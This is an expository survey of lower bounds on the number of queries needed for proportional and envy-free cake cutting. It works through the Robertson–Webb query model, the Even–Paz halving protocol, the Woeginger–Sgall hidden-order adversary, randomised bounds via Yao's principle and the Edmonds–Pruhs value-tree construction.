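# Lower bounds on queries and cuts for proportional and envy-free cake cutting

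## The cake, the two fairness conditions and the queries

Cake cutting is the problem of dividing a resource among several people who value its parts differently, so that each receives a fair share by her own measure. The cake stands for any resource that can be split at any point and whose parts differ, such as land, the contents of an estate or hours on a shared computer. According to *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (Mehra and Psomas, 2025), the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proposed the problem while in hiding during the Second World War. In 1948 he published a solution by his colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster and asked how few cuts a fair division needs.

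A working procedure shows that some number of cuts, or of questions put to the participants, is enough. A lower bound proves that every procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet, fails for some group of participants if it uses fewer than a certain number. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what a procedure may do, and for decades there was none. Woeginger and Sgall, in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, remark that most earlier papers simply described a series of steps and proved that the outcome had nice properties. That is enough to show that something is possible, but not to prove a lower bound.

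### Valuations and shares

The cake is the interval [0,1], and n agents divide it (many papers say "players"). Each agent has a valuation, a function v that gives every interval of cake a number. Four conditions hold for v:

- No interval has negative value.
- The value of two disjoint intervals together is the sum of their values.
- The whole cake is worth exactly 1.
- Any interval can be split in any ratio of value.

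The last condition rules out atoms, which are single points that have value, so it does not matter who gets the endpoint of an interval. We can picture an agent's valuation as a curve above the cake, high where she likes the cake and low where she does not. The value of an interval is the area under the part of the curve above it.

This model fits an estate of separate objects only roughly. Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, imagine the objects lined up along the interval in an arbitrary order, and consider the model reasonable as long as each object is worth little compared with the total. Because the order is arbitrary, an heir has no particular reason to want neighbouring objects, so a share (what one agent receives) may be any finite union of intervals. A share is connected if it is a single interval, and a division is connected if all its shares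 are.

### Proportional and envy-free

A division is proportional if every agent values her own share at 1/n or more. It is envy-free if no agent values another's share above her own. Neither condition requires comparing one agent's valuations with another's.

Envy-freeness is the stronger of the two. Take an envy-free division and an agent with valuation v, and write S₁ for her own share and S₂, …, Sₙ for the others. No share is worth more to her than S₁, so

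v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … + v(Sₙ) ≤ n · v(S₁).

The shares together make up the whole cake, so the left side equals 1, and v(S₁) is at least 1/n. This argument depends on handing out all of the cake. If some may be thrown away, as Mehra and Psomas point out, then giving nobody anything is envy-free, so envy-freeness no longer guarantees anyone any cake.

With two agents, a division is proportional if and only if it is envy-free. An agent who values her share at 1/2 or more values the other share at 1/2 or less, so she does not envy it. With three agents, a proportional division can leave envy. Suppose agent 1 values the left third of the cake at 1/3, the middle third at 2/3 and the right third at 0, with the value spread evenly within each third, while agents 2 and 3 value the whole cake evenly. If agent 1 gets the left third, agent 2 the middle and agent 3 the right, each agent values her own share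 at exactly 1/3, so the division is proportional. But agent 1 envies agent 2, whose share she values at 2/3. Proportionality limits the total value an agent assigns to the others' shares, but not how that value is divided among them. Swapping the shares of agents 1 and 2 removes the envy in this example, since agent 2 values all three thirds equally. In general, reassigning the same pieces may not be enough.

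Envy-free divisions exist for all valuations, even with every share in one piece, so the hard part is finding one.

### What a protocol may ask

A valuation is an infinite object, and a protocol, the procedure that arrives at the division, cannot read it in full. It has to put questions to the agents. In a textbook of 1998 Jack Robertson and William Webb described two kinds of question that cover nearly everything in the earlier literature, and Woeginger and Sgall later turned the description into a formal model and named it the Robertson–Webb model. The two queries are:

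- Evalᵢ(x, y), which asks agent i for her value of the interval from x to y.
- Cutᵢ(x, α), which asks agent i for the point y at which the interval from x to y reaches the value α.

Agent 1 in the example above answers Eval₁(0, 1/2) with 2/3, because she gets 1/3 from the left third and 1/3 from the first half of the middle third. She answers Cut₁(0, 1/2) with 5/12. She can truthfully answer Cut₁(0, 1) with any point from 2/3 onwards, since the right third is worth nothing to her. The usual convention is to name the leftmost such point.

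In a Cut query, the agent only marks the cake, and the protocol may later divide it there or ignore the mark. Procaccia sets out the other rules in *Thou Shalt Covet Thy Neighbor's Cake*. The protocol is adaptive, so each query may depend on all earlier answers. Its query complexity is the number of queries it needs on the worst possible valuations, and the query complexity of a problem is that of the best protocol for it. Computation is not counted, so once a protocol has learned enough to determine a fair division, it may output one without further queries, however long the computation takes.

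Counting queries but not calculation makes lower bounds stronger. A proof that n² queries are necessary holds even against a protocol with unlimited computing power, because the protocol still needs information that only the agents have. The usual theory of sorting similarly counts comparisons between items and ignores the bookkeeping. Positive results are weaker under this measure, since a protocol that makes few queries may still be slow to run.

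*Cutting Down the Tower* (2026) also distinguishes between finite and bounded protocols, a distinction that matters a great deal for envy-freeness. A protocol is finite if it stops on every collection of valuations, though the number of queries may depend on those valuations. It is bounded if the number of queries is always at most some function of n alone.

### Three protocols to measure against

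The oldest method for two agents is cut-and-choose. Agent 1 splits the cake into halves that are worth the same to her, and agent 2 picks whichever half she likes better. It needs two queries: Cut₁(0, 1/2), which returns a point y, and Eval₂(0, y), which returns agent 2's value for the piece to the left of y. If that value is at least 1/2, agent 2 gets the left piece; otherwise she gets the right. The resulting allocation is proportional, and with two agents any proportional allocation is also envy-free.

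Banach and Knaster's protocol, last diminisher, extends the idea to n agents. Traditionally, one agent cuts off a piece that she values at 1/n, the others in turn may trim it if they think it is too big, and the last agent to cut or trim it takes it. In the simpler query version, every agent marks the point at which the cake to its left is worth 1/n to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to her mark and leaves. The other agents' marks are at or to the right of hers, so they each value that piece at no more than 1/n and the remaining cake at (n−1)/n or more. They can then repeat this, each marking off a further 1/n from the new left end. The final agent takes whatever remains, which is worth at least 1/n to her.

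The rounds use n, n−1, and so on down to 2 Cut queries, for a total of (n+2)(n−1)/2, which is O(n²). For eight agents, the total is 35.

Last diminisher does not guarantee envy-freeness. It produces the three-agent division above if ties go to the agent with the lower number. All three agents mark the point 1/3, and agent 1 takes the left third and leaves. She then has no say in how the others split the part she liked best. An agent never envies those who left before her, but she may envy those who stay after she leaves.

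In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster protocol, which splits the group in half at every step instead of removing one agent at a time. With eight agents, an agent's k/8-point is the point with k/8 of her value to its left. In the first round all eight agents mark their 4/8-points, and the protocol cuts the cake at the fourth mark from the left. The four agents whose marks lie at or to the left of the cut will share the left part, which each of them values at 1/2 or more. The other four, whose marks lie at or to the right of the cut, will share the right part, which each of them also values at 1/2 or more. Each group of four then divides its part in the same way, and so does each resulting pair.

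| Round | Groups | What each agent marks | Cut queries | Least value of her group's part afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one group of eight | her 4/8-point | 8 | 4/8 |
| 2 | two groups of four | her 2/8-point (left group) or 6/8-point (right group) | 8 | 2/8 |
| 3 | four pairs | her 1/8-, 3/8-, 5/8- or 7/8-point, by pair from left to right | 8 | 1/8 |

The second round needs a check because the agents no longer all share the same part of the cake. Suppose we cut the left group's part at the second mark from the left. The two agents with the leftmost marks each value the cake to the left of the cut at 2/8 or more. The other two have their 2/8-points at or to the right of the cut, and their 4/8-points lie inside the group's part because that is how they were assigned to the left group. For each of these two agents, the cake between their 2/8-point and their 4/8-point is worth 2/8,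 and all of it is on their side of the cut. The same reasoning applies to the right group and to the third round.

Three rounds of eight marks take 24 Cut queries, compared with 35 for last diminisher. In general, n agents each make one mark in each of about log₂ n rounds, so the total is O(n log n). For 1,024 agents, this method takes 10,240 queries, while last diminisher takes 524,799.

The exact number of queries depends on how the protocol is described. In *Cake Cutting*, a lecture from his course at Harvard, Procaccia (2026) has each agent halve the current part by her own valuation. She must first evaluate that part, so every mark takes an Eval query as well as a Cut query, and the total is 2n log₂ n, or 48 for eight agents. The version in the table avoids the Eval queries by asking for fixed points measured from the left end of the whole cake. Both counts are of order n log n, but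 a reader comparing exact figures between papers needs to know which version each one uses.

### Why the questions need a fixed form

Woeginger and Sgall describe a protocol that appears to beat these bounds with only 2n−1 cuts. It relies on the position of a cut being a real number, which can encode any amount of information.

First, every agent makes one cut at a position of her choice, which encodes her 1/n-point, her 2/n-point and so on up to her (n−1)/n-point. To encode these n−1 numbers as one, she interleaves their digits: the first digit of each number, then the second digit of each, and so on. The protocol decodes the n positions and simulates last diminisher without cutting anything. It then tells the agents to make the n−1 cuts that the result requires. An agent who does not cut where she had announced gets an empty share as punishment. Every honest agent gets 1/n or more. If agents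 may announce real numbers, the encoding cuts are unnecessary and n−1 cuts are left, the fewest that can separate n shares.

Procaccia extends the trick by noting that all possible valuations can be mapped one-to-one into [0,1], so a single answer can encode an agent's entire valuation. After one answer from each of the n agents, the answers determine all the valuations, so the protocol can compute even an envy-free division without further queries.

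Woeginger and Sgall call such protocols "artificial, unnatural and uninteresting", and it is hard to disagree, since these protocols put the whole difficulty of the problem into one answer and then count it as one. A rule that only counts cuts cannot exclude them, but the Robertson–Webb model does so by restricting the form of the queries. In that model the answer to Cutᵢ(0, 1/2) must be the real half-point of the agent's valuation, so she cannot use it to send a message about something else.

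This rule assumes that agents answer truthfully. Woeginger and Sgall argue that the assumption matters little. If an agent's answers fit some valuation, the protocol gives her a fair share according to that valuation. If that is not her real valuation, she lied and has no right to complain. If her answers contradict one another, the protocol can replace them with consistent ones and continue. In both cases, the guarantee to honest agents still holds. A lower bound does not need to treat dishonest agents separately, because it is enough to show that a protocol fails when all agents are honest.

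### Three counts under one name

In papers on cake cutting, "the number of cuts" or "complexity" can refer to any of three quantities: the total number of queries, the number of Cut queries, or the number of output cuts, which are the boundaries between shares in the final division. Both protocols for eight agents above produce seven output cuts, but one makes 35 Cut queries and the other makes 24.

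The older literature counted Cut queries but not evaluations, because many cuts could leave people with crumbs. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, recall that Even and Paz did not count the evaluations in their own protocols, and that Robertson and Webb titled a chapter of their textbook "Pieces or Crumbs". Edmonds and Pruhs find this reasoning unconvincing when the cake stands for something else, such as an inheritance. They see no good reason to think that heirs find it easier to name the value of a given lot than to name a lot of a given value, so they count both kinds of query equally. Most work on lower bounds since then has also done so, and this seems the better measure for a procedure that has to get its information from people.

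Counting only Cut queries can give a different answer from counting all queries. Even and Paz also gave a randomised protocol that uses O(n) Cut queries on average but on the order of n log n evaluations. They conjectured that no deterministic protocol could use only O(n) Cut queries, and the conjecture stayed open until 2026, long after the total number of queries needed had been settled.

The number of Cut queries a protocol makes can differ from the number of cuts in the division it outputs. Even and Paz proved that every proportional protocol for n ≥ 3 agents needs more than n−1 Cut queries, although n−1 cuts are enough to divide the cake proportionally. When evaluations are not counted, the minimum numbers of Cut queries for three, four and five agents are 3, 4 and 6, and the resulting divisions have 2, 3 and 4 cuts.

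*Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, October 2026) studies divisions in which each agent's share has length exactly 1/n and is worth at least 1/n to her. It proves that 2n−2 output cuts are always enough and sometimes necessary, but that no deterministic protocol finds such a division with finitely many queries on every input, even for two agents with identical valuations.

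In that case, suppose a window of length 1/2 slides along the cake from the left end to the right. Its values at the two ends add up to 1, so if one is above 1/2 the other is below, and at some position in between the window is worth exactly 1/2. Two output cuts at the edges of the window then solve the problem. But the protocol has to find this position exactly, and each query only narrows down where it may be. Kawase and colleagues show that O(n²/ε) queries are enough if each agent accepts a value of 1/n − ε, still with at most 2n−2 output cuts.

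The query model also has different versions. In Woeginger and Sgall's, a Cut query always measures from the left end of the whole cake, and an Eval query may refer only to a point that an earlier Cut query returned. Procaccia, like Edmonds and Pruhs, allows both queries on any interval. For most purposes the difference matters little, because queries on an interval can be replaced by queries from the left end. An Eval of the interval from x to y is the difference of two Evals from the left end. A Cut query that starts at x becomes an Eval up to x followed by a Cut query from the left end, with the two values added. These replacements at most double the number of queries. The substantive difference is that the wider version allows Evals at points that no agent has marked. A lower bound for the wider version also holds for the narrower one.

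The restriction does matter when only Cut queries count. If evaluations were allowed anywhere, a protocol could ask an agent for her value of the left half of the cake, then of the left quarter or the left three quarters depending on the answer, and continue in this way to approximate her half-point as closely as it liked without a single Cut query. Counting Cut queries alone therefore makes sense only if evaluations are allowed only at points already marked.

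Woeginger and Sgall use the name "Robertson–Webb model" for the version in which evaluations don't count as queries, while later authors mostly use it for the model in which both cuts and evaluations count. Woeginger and Sgall prove their lower bound in what they call a restricted model, where evaluations count and shares must be connected.

### How to prove that a number of queries is necessary

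Most cake-cutting lower bounds are proved by adversary arguments, in which an imagined opponent answers the protocol's queries, revealing as little as possible while staying consistent with some valuation. The smallest case has two agents, and the claim is that one query can never guarantee a proportional division.

Suppose some deterministic protocol needs only one query and, without loss of generality, puts it to agent 1. The adversary answers as though agent 1 valued the whole cake evenly, and the protocol then announces a division. If agent 2's share leaves out some interval, the adversary declares that all of her value is spread evenly over that interval. This is consistent with the answer given, because agent 2 was never queried, and it makes her share worth 0 to her instead of the 1/2 she is owed. If her share leaves out no interval, she has the whole cake and agent 1 has nothing,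 so the protocol fails in this case too.

The adversary can settle agent 2's valuation after seeing the division because the protocol is deterministic. If the two valuations were fixed in advance and the protocol were run again, it would put the same query to agent 1, get the same answer and announce the same division. The protocol therefore fails for an ordinary pair of agents with fixed valuations, and the adversary is only a way of finding such a pair.

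Two queries are therefore necessary, and cut-and-choose shows that two are enough. The same argument applies to any agent the protocol never queries, so with n agents, each must answer at least one query, and proportional division needs at least n queries. Closing the gap between this lower bound and Even and Paz's n log n upper bound requires a better adversary.

Stronger arguments follow the same plan but track more carefully the set of valuations that agree with all the answers so far. The adversary picks each answer to keep a wide range of valuations in this set, and wins if the protocol stops while the set still contains valuations for which the protocol's division is unfair.

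The adversary may give the protocol more information than a query requests. When the protocol queries an interval, Procaccia's adversary also reveals the agent's values for the cake to the left and right of it. This can only help the protocol, which can ignore the extra information, so a lower bound that holds with it also holds without it. The extra information simplifies the proof because the answers about an agent then always amount to a list of neighbouring intervals with known values, and reveal nothing about the inside of each interval.

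Edmonds and Pruhs define the complexity of a randomised protocol as the expected number of queries on the worst valuations. An adversary who waits to see the division can no longer prove a lower bound, because a second run may go differently. The standard remedy is a principle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao stated in 1977, which turns a lower bound for deterministic protocols on random valuations into one for randomised protocols on their worst valuations. If a randomised protocol tosses all its coins before it starts, the rest of the run is deterministic, so the protocol amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. Suppose the valuations are also drawn at random, from a distribution chosen in advance, and every correct deterministic protocol needs at least q queries on average over that distribution. Then a random choice among such protocols also needs at least q on average,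 so for some particular valuations the expected number of queries is at least q.

This argument assumes that the protocol always produces a fair division. Edmonds and Pruhs note that allowing an occasional unfair division helps little in proportional division, because checking a division takes only a linear number of queries, and one can rerun the protocol if the check fails.

The hard part is choosing a distribution of inputs that is difficult on average for every deterministic protocol but regular enough that the average can be calculated. In *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*, Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) start from a family of inputs that Woeginger and Sgall built for deterministic protocols, in which a hidden order of the agents determines where each agent's share must lie along the cake. They choose this order uniformly at random from the n! possibilities. When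 shares must be connected, every deterministic protocol then needs on the order of n log n queries on average to discover the hidden order, and by Yao's principle the same bound holds for randomized protocols.

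## Proportional shares in one piece each: at least n log n queries

Even and Paz's halving protocol takes about n log₂ n queries, while the simple adversary argument shows only that n are necessary. Sorting n items by comparing two at a time also takes on the order of n log n comparisons. Connected shares put the agents in order from the left end of the cake to the right, which raises the question of whether a protocol has to sort the agents to divide the cake.

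### Sorting numbers with a cake

In 2003, Magdon-Ismail, Busch and Krishnamoorthy showed in *Cake-Cutting is Not a Piece of Cake* that any proportional protocol can be used to sort n different positive integers. Each agent is given one of the integers. An agent with the number x spreads her value evenly over the cake from 0 to 1/nˣ and places no value on the rest. With three agents and the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the valued stretches end at 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27.

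For any two agents, the shorter stretch is at most 1/n as long as the longer one. The agent with the longer stretch needs at least 1/n of it, which is at least the length of the shorter stretch. She cannot have all of the shorter stretch, because the other agent needs some of it, so part of her share must lie to the right of that stretch. If shares are connected, her whole share then lies to the right of the other agent's. The shares therefore appear from left to right in decreasing order of the agents' numbers. When shares consist of several intervals, the same argument applies to the rightmost interval that each agent receives from her own stretch.

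Sorting takes on the order of n log n comparisons, so whoever runs the protocol must make that many too, provided the pieces can be labeled by their order along the cake in time proportional to the number of pieces. Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, who state this condition, knew of no protocol that fails it and conjectured that none exists.

This bound on calculation leaves the number of queries open. In these instances, the answer to Cutᵢ(0, 1) is the end of agent i's stretch, which reveals her number. After n queries the protocol knows every valuation and still has to sort n known numbers, but the Robertson–Webb model does not count that work. Woeginger and Sgall point out that O(n) Cut queries solve all of these instances, even with connected shares. To get a bound on Cut queries, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues have to assume that the number of comparisons is at most a constant multiple of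 the number of cuts. The protocols known in 2003 all satisfied this assumption, but a protocol that calculates more between queries need not.

Magdon-Ismail and colleagues have another bound that allows unlimited calculation, but it covers only what they call phased protocols. In each phase, every agent who has no share yet marks one piece of cake, and the ends of that piece must come from earlier phases. Last diminisher and halving both work this way. For any phased protocol, there are valuations under which all the agents who must mark the same uncut piece mark it at the same point, so the marks do not distinguish them. They conclude that a phased protocol needs on the order of n log n Cut queries even to give every agent a share of some positive value. A protocol that puts several queries in a row to one agent is not phased, so this bound does not apply to it.

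### Valuations that allow only one order

Proving a general lower bound on queries requires valuations that no single answer reveals. In September 2003, Sgall and Woeginger announced such a construction in *A lower bound for cake cutting*, and their later journal article, *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, gives it in full. They proved that every deterministic proportional protocol that gives each agent a single interval needs Ω(n log n) queries in the worst case, counting both Cut and Eval queries.

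In their instances, all the value lies in n+1 small regions of the cake, numbered 0 to n from left to right. Region 0 is at the left end and is the same for everyone. Each other region i is a cluster of n points just to the right of i/(n+1), spaced ε apart, with ε less than 1/n⁴. Every agent has her i/n-point at one of these points, and no two agents share a point. Her value in the cluster lies within ε/2 of her point, with i/(n²+n) immediately to the left and (n−i)/(n²+n) immediately to the right. These add up to 1/(n+1), so each agent values all n+1 regions equally. The numbers for three agents and ε = 0.01 are as follows.

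| Region | Possible positions of an agent's point | Value just left of her point | Value just right of her point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 3/12 |
| 1 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 | 1/12 | 2/12 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 | 3/12 | none |

An agent needs a share worth at least 1/n to her, but a whole region is worth only 1/(n+1), so her share must include parts of at least two regions. The n−1 output cuts split the n+1 regions into at most 2n parts, so each of the n shares contains exactly two parts. The i-th cut from the left must therefore go through region i, and the i-th share from the left contains parts of regions i−1 and i only.

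An order of the agents is fair exactly when, in every region i from 1 to n−1, the point of the agent in place i lies to the left of the point of the agent in place i+1. This is necessary because the agents who get the shares on either side of the cut through region i both need some of their value in that region, and their value there lies in separate small intervals. It is sufficient because cutting each region i at the i/n-point of the agent in place i gives every agent at least 1/n.

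The adversary now picks a secret order of the agents and arranges each region i to fit it. The agents before place i in the secret order take the first i−1 points, the agent in place i takes the i-th point, and the later agents take the rest. The secret order is then fair because, in region i, the agent in place i+1 always comes after the agent in place i.

No other order is fair. Suppose the protocol announces a different one, and let i+1 be the number of the first share from the left whose agent has secret place at most i. Such a share exists, because otherwise every agent's secret place would be at least the number of her share, which is possible only if the two orders are the same. The agent who gets share i has secret place at least i, because share i+1 is the first such share. In region i her point is therefore to the right of the point of the agent who gets share i+1, so no cut there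 can satisfy them both.

Suppose the secret order of three agents is 2, 3, 1, and their points in region 1 are 0.26 for agent 2, 0.27 for agent 3 and 0.28 for agent 1. In region 2 their points are 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 in the same order. Cutting at 0.26 and 0.52 gives agents 2, 3 and 1 shares they value at 1/3, 5/12 and 1/2 respectively. If agent 1 instead gets the middle piece and agent 3 the last, agent 1 needs the second cut to lie beyond 0.525, where her value in region 2 begins. But agent 3's value in that region ends at 0.525, so agent 3 gets value only from region 3, which is worth 1/4 to her.

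### What one answer can reveal

A protocol learns nothing more by asking for points other than the i/n-points. Any point that an agent names in answer to a Cut query lies in one of her small intervals, since she has no value elsewhere. The protocol may know in advance how value is distributed inside these intervals, so it can calculate her i/n-point from any other point in the same interval, and vice versa. With three agents, for example, region 1 accounts for the values between 1/4 and 1/2, so a query for an agent's 0.4-point reveals the same information as a query for her 1/3-point.

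Eval queries give the protocol no advantage over Cut queries. Suppose one agent has named her i/n-point and the protocol asks a second agent for the value of the cake to the left of it. The second agent answers i/(n+1) if her own i/n-point lies further right and (i+1)/(n+1) if it lies further left. A Cut query for her i/n-point would also show which side it lies on, and would give its exact position. Arndt and colleagues therefore replace every Eval query with one Cut query, which leaves the total number of queries unchanged. Allowing queries that start anywhere on the cake at most halves the bound, so its order stays the same.

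What remains are Cut queries for i/n-points. When the protocol asks agent p for hers, the adversary looks up her place in the secret order:

- If her place is before i, the answer is the leftmost point of region i that no agent has named yet.
- If her place is i, the answer is the i-th point.
- If her place is after i, the answer is the rightmost point that no agent has named yet.

All three possible answers can be computed before the query, so the answer reveals only whether agent p comes before, at or after place i.

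A deterministic protocol chooses each query using only the earlier answers. After t queries there are at most 3ᵗ sequences of answers, so the protocol can announce at most 3ᵗ orders. Each of the n! secret orders requires a different announcement, so 3ᵗ must be at least n!, and t must be at least log₃(n!). At least half the factors of n! are n/2 or larger, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2), and t is therefore at least of order n log n.

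### The bound in numbers

For three agents there are six orders, and log₃ 6 is about 1.63, so at least two queries are necessary. If the protocol knows that the valuations come from this family, it can find the order with two queries by asking agents 1 and 2 for their 2/3-points.

| Agent 1's 2/3-point | Agent 2's 2/3-point | Only fair order, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 1, 2, 3 |
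| 0.51 | 0.53 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 0.53 | 0.51 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 3, 2, 1 |

For arbitrary valuations, two queries are too few because every agent must answer at least one. For up to six agents, this simpler argument gives a bound at least as good as the one from counting orders. Counting orders first gives a stronger bound at seven agents, where log₃ 5,040 is about 7.76, so at least eight queries are necessary.

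For eight agents there are 40,320 orders, and log₃ 40,320 is about 9.65. Every protocol therefore needs at least ten queries on some input, while halving uses 24. Magdon-Ismail and colleagues give a formula for halving that yields 17 for eight agents, but it counts only Cut queries. The two figures agree if one agent in each of the seven groups evaluates the chosen cut instead of making her own mark, so that the 24 queries consist of 17 Cuts and seven Evals.

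The ratio of halving's queries to the lower bound falls as n grows. For 1,024 agents, halving uses 10,240 queries and the lower bound is 5,533. The ratio approaches log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so for very large n even a perfect protocol could save little more than a third of halving's queries.

### Sorting by rank, and the cost of asking in batches

In *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) show that these instances encode sorting with rank queries. Each query tests whether a given item's rank is below, at or above i, rather than comparing two items. They show that this sorting problem is equivalent to dividing a cake proportionally into connected shares.

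The equivalence also holds when a protocol must work in a fixed number of rounds, sending all the queries in a round before seeing any of that round's answers. This matters in practice if each exchange with the agents is slow. With k rounds, both problems take on the order of k·n^(1+1/k) queries. Brânzei and colleagues describe a three-round protocol for 1,000 agents, in which every agent marks nine points per round. The first round sorts the agents into ten groups of 100, the second divides each group into ten groups of ten, and the third separates the individuals. This takes 27,000 queries, compared with about 10,000 for halving, which needs ten rounds.

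With a single round, each of the 1,000 agents marks all 999 of her dividing points, which takes 999,000 queries. At least 499,500 are necessary. If two agents are not asked about either of two neighbouring ranks, an adversary can give them those ranks, and the answers will not show which agent comes first. So for each pair of neighbouring ranks, at least 999 agents must answer a query about one of the two. There are 500 separate pairs, and 500 × 999 = 499,500.

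### Randomised protocols

Woeginger and Sgall asked at the end of their paper whether the bound extends to randomised protocols. Edmonds and Pruhs wrote that it "can be seen to hold against randomized protocols", but gave no proof. Brânzei and colleagues proved a version for protocols limited to k rounds by combining their equivalence with Noga Alon and Yossi Azar's 1988 result on sorting. In May 2026, Arndt and colleagues proved the bound without a limit on rounds.

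Their proof applies Yao's principle to a secret order drawn uniformly at random. Yao's principle requires a distribution fixed in advance, but in the deterministic proof the exact arrangement within a region depends on the order in which the protocol queries the agents. Arndt and colleagues therefore also randomise each region. The agent in place i still has the i-th point, but the agents before her occupy the first i−1 points and those after her occupy the remaining points, each group in random order.

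A Cut query can now have as many as n different answers instead of three, so counting sequences of answers alone would give a bound of only log(n!) divided by log n, which is of order n. But the extra detail doesn't help the protocol. Given that agent p comes before place i, her exact position among the first i−1 points is random and gives no further information about the secret order, so all the orders that are still possible remain equally likely.

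The proof then shows by induction that, if N orders are still possible, the protocol needs at least log₃ N more queries on average. When N is 1 this is zero, so there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, suppose the next query asks for agent p's i/n-point. Let a, b and c be the fractions of the N orders that put her before, at and after place i. Because the orders are equally likely, these fractions are also the probabilities of the three outcomes. By the induction hypothesis, the expected number of queries, including this one, is at least

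1 + a log₃(aN) + b log₃(bN) + c log₃(cN) = log₃ N + 1 + (a log₃ a + b log₃ b + c log₃ c).

The function x log₃ x is convex (its graph curves upwards), so for three fractions that add up to 1, the sum in brackets is smallest when all three are equal. The sum is then −1, which cancels the 1 in front, so the whole expression is at least log₃ N. Therefore no query reduces log₃ N by more than 1 on average, and a query that splits the orders unevenly reduces it by less. With eight agents, a first query for someone's 4/8-point splits the orders in the proportions 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8, and the average reduction is about 0.89.

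At the start N is n!, so every deterministic protocol needs at least log₃(n!) queries on average, and a randomised protocol needs at least that many in expectation on some input. For eight agents this bound is 9.65, essentially the same as in the deterministic case. Randomness can therefore improve on halving by at most a constant factor. The paper's abstract refers to any randomised algorithm, but the theorem covers only those that give connected shares.

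### What the bound rules out, and where it stops

Any protocol for exact proportional division into connected shares needs at least on the order of n log n queries, when every query is counted. Better-chosen queries, more computation and randomization can change only the constant factor. When Woeginger and Sgall published the theorem, every discrete protocol they knew of produced connected shares, so the restriction to such shares excluded none of them, but the proof depends on it.

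If shares may consist of two intervals, O(n) Cut queries are enough for the same instances. The protocol can give each agent two of the small intervals that contain her value, which together are worth 2/(n+1) to her, more than the 1/n she needs. Different agents' intervals do not overlap, so the order of the agents no longer matters. Woeginger and Sgall could not adapt the proof even to a circular cake, which differs only in that one agent's share may include both ends of the interval. Edmonds and Pruhs later needed a different method to prove a bound of the same order for shares of several intervals.

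These instances are also hard only if each agent must receive a full 1/n. If each accepted 1/(n+1) instead, the protocol could cut in the empty stretches between regions and hand out the pieces in any order, without any queries. Approximate division may still be hard for other valuations, but a lower bound for it needs different instances.

Finally, the proof works only if Eval queries are counted. If they are not, a protocol that has found the agent in place i can have all the others evaluate the cake to the left of her i/n-point. Their answers show who comes before her and who comes after, so the protocol can split them into two groups without further Cut queries and deal with each group separately. Woeginger and Sgall used this to solve their own instances with O(n log log n) Cut queries, and the protocol that Arndt and colleagues published in June 2026 needs only O(n).

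## Proportional shares made of several pieces: still n log n queries

The hidden-order instances stop being hard when shares may consist of several intervals, because the order of the agents no longer matters. Edmonds and Pruhs therefore dropped the comparison with sorting and asked what a single agent's share must look like.

The shares do not overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1, and fewer than half of the agents can have a share wider than 2/n. Edmonds and Pruhs call a share thin if its width is at most 2/n, and rich if it is worth a fair amount to its owner, which for proportional division means at least 1/n. More than half of the agents must therefore get a share that is both thin and rich. Such a share needs only half the cake's average value per unit of width, but it can still be hard to find, because an agent's value may lie in a few narrow places and asking her very little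 does not reveal where they are.

### The value tree

Edmonds and Pruhs hide the dense places by building each agent's valuation from a tree. They take n to be twice a power of three. The root stands for the whole cake, and each node's three children stand for the left, middle and right thirds of its interval. After L = log₃(n/2) levels of splitting, there are n/2 leaves, each of width 2/n. Two of the three edges below each node are light and each pass on 1/4 of the node's value, while the third is heavy and passes on 1/2. A leaf's value is the product of these fractions along the path from the root, spread evenly over the leaf's width.

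With 54 agents the tree has three levels and 27 leaves, and a rich leaf is one worth at least 1/54.

| Heavy edges on the path | Number of leaves | Value of each leaf | Rich? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/64 | no |
| 1 | 12 | 1/32 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | yes |

One heavy edge is enough here, but taller trees need more. With 118,098 agents, the tree has ten levels and a leaf needs four heavy edges, which make it worth 1/65,536. Three would make it worth only 1/131,072, which is too little.

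The general condition also covers approximate fairness, where each agent must get only 1/(cn) for some c ≥ 1. A leaf with q heavy edges has the value 2^q/4^L and the width 1/3^L, so its density is 2^q · (3/4)^L. A value of 1/(cn) on a width of 2/n is a density of 1/(2c). A leaf is therefore rich if and only if

q ≥ L · log₂(4/3) − log₂(2c) ≈ 0.415 L − 1 − log₂ c.

Edmonds and Pruhs state the density threshold as 2/c, but their definitions give 1/(2c). The error increases the number of heavy edges by two but doesn't change the order of growth.

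### How the adversary answers

The protocol may be given the shape of the tree, but not which edges are heavy. The adversary chooses the heavy edges as it answers queries, and reveals the weights it has fixed.

To answer Eval(x, y), the adversary follows the path from the root to the leaf that contains x. Edges that already have a weight keep it. If an edge on the path has no weight yet, the adversary makes it light, and makes one of the other two edges at that node light and the other heavy. It then does the same for y. The weights along the two paths determine the value to the left of x and to the left of y, and the answer is the difference.

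Suppose the first query to one of 54 agents is Eval(0, 1/2), and the adversary puts the heavy edge on the right each time. The point 1/2 lies in the middle leaf. The interval from 0 to 1/2 consists of the left third of the cake, worth 1/4, a ninth worth 1/16, a leaf worth 1/64 and half of the middle leaf, worth 1/128, so the answer is 43/128.

A Cut query is harder to answer, because the adversary is given a value and must find the point. For Cut(x, α), it first follows the path to x as before, then moves down towards the unknown end point y. Suppose it reaches a node worth V whose edges have no weights yet, and the piece from the node's left end to y must be worth β. If β is at most V/2, the adversary gives the edges the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 from left to right, which puts y in the left or middle child. If β is more than V/2, it uses 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which puts y in the middle or right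 child. In both cases the next edge towards y is light.

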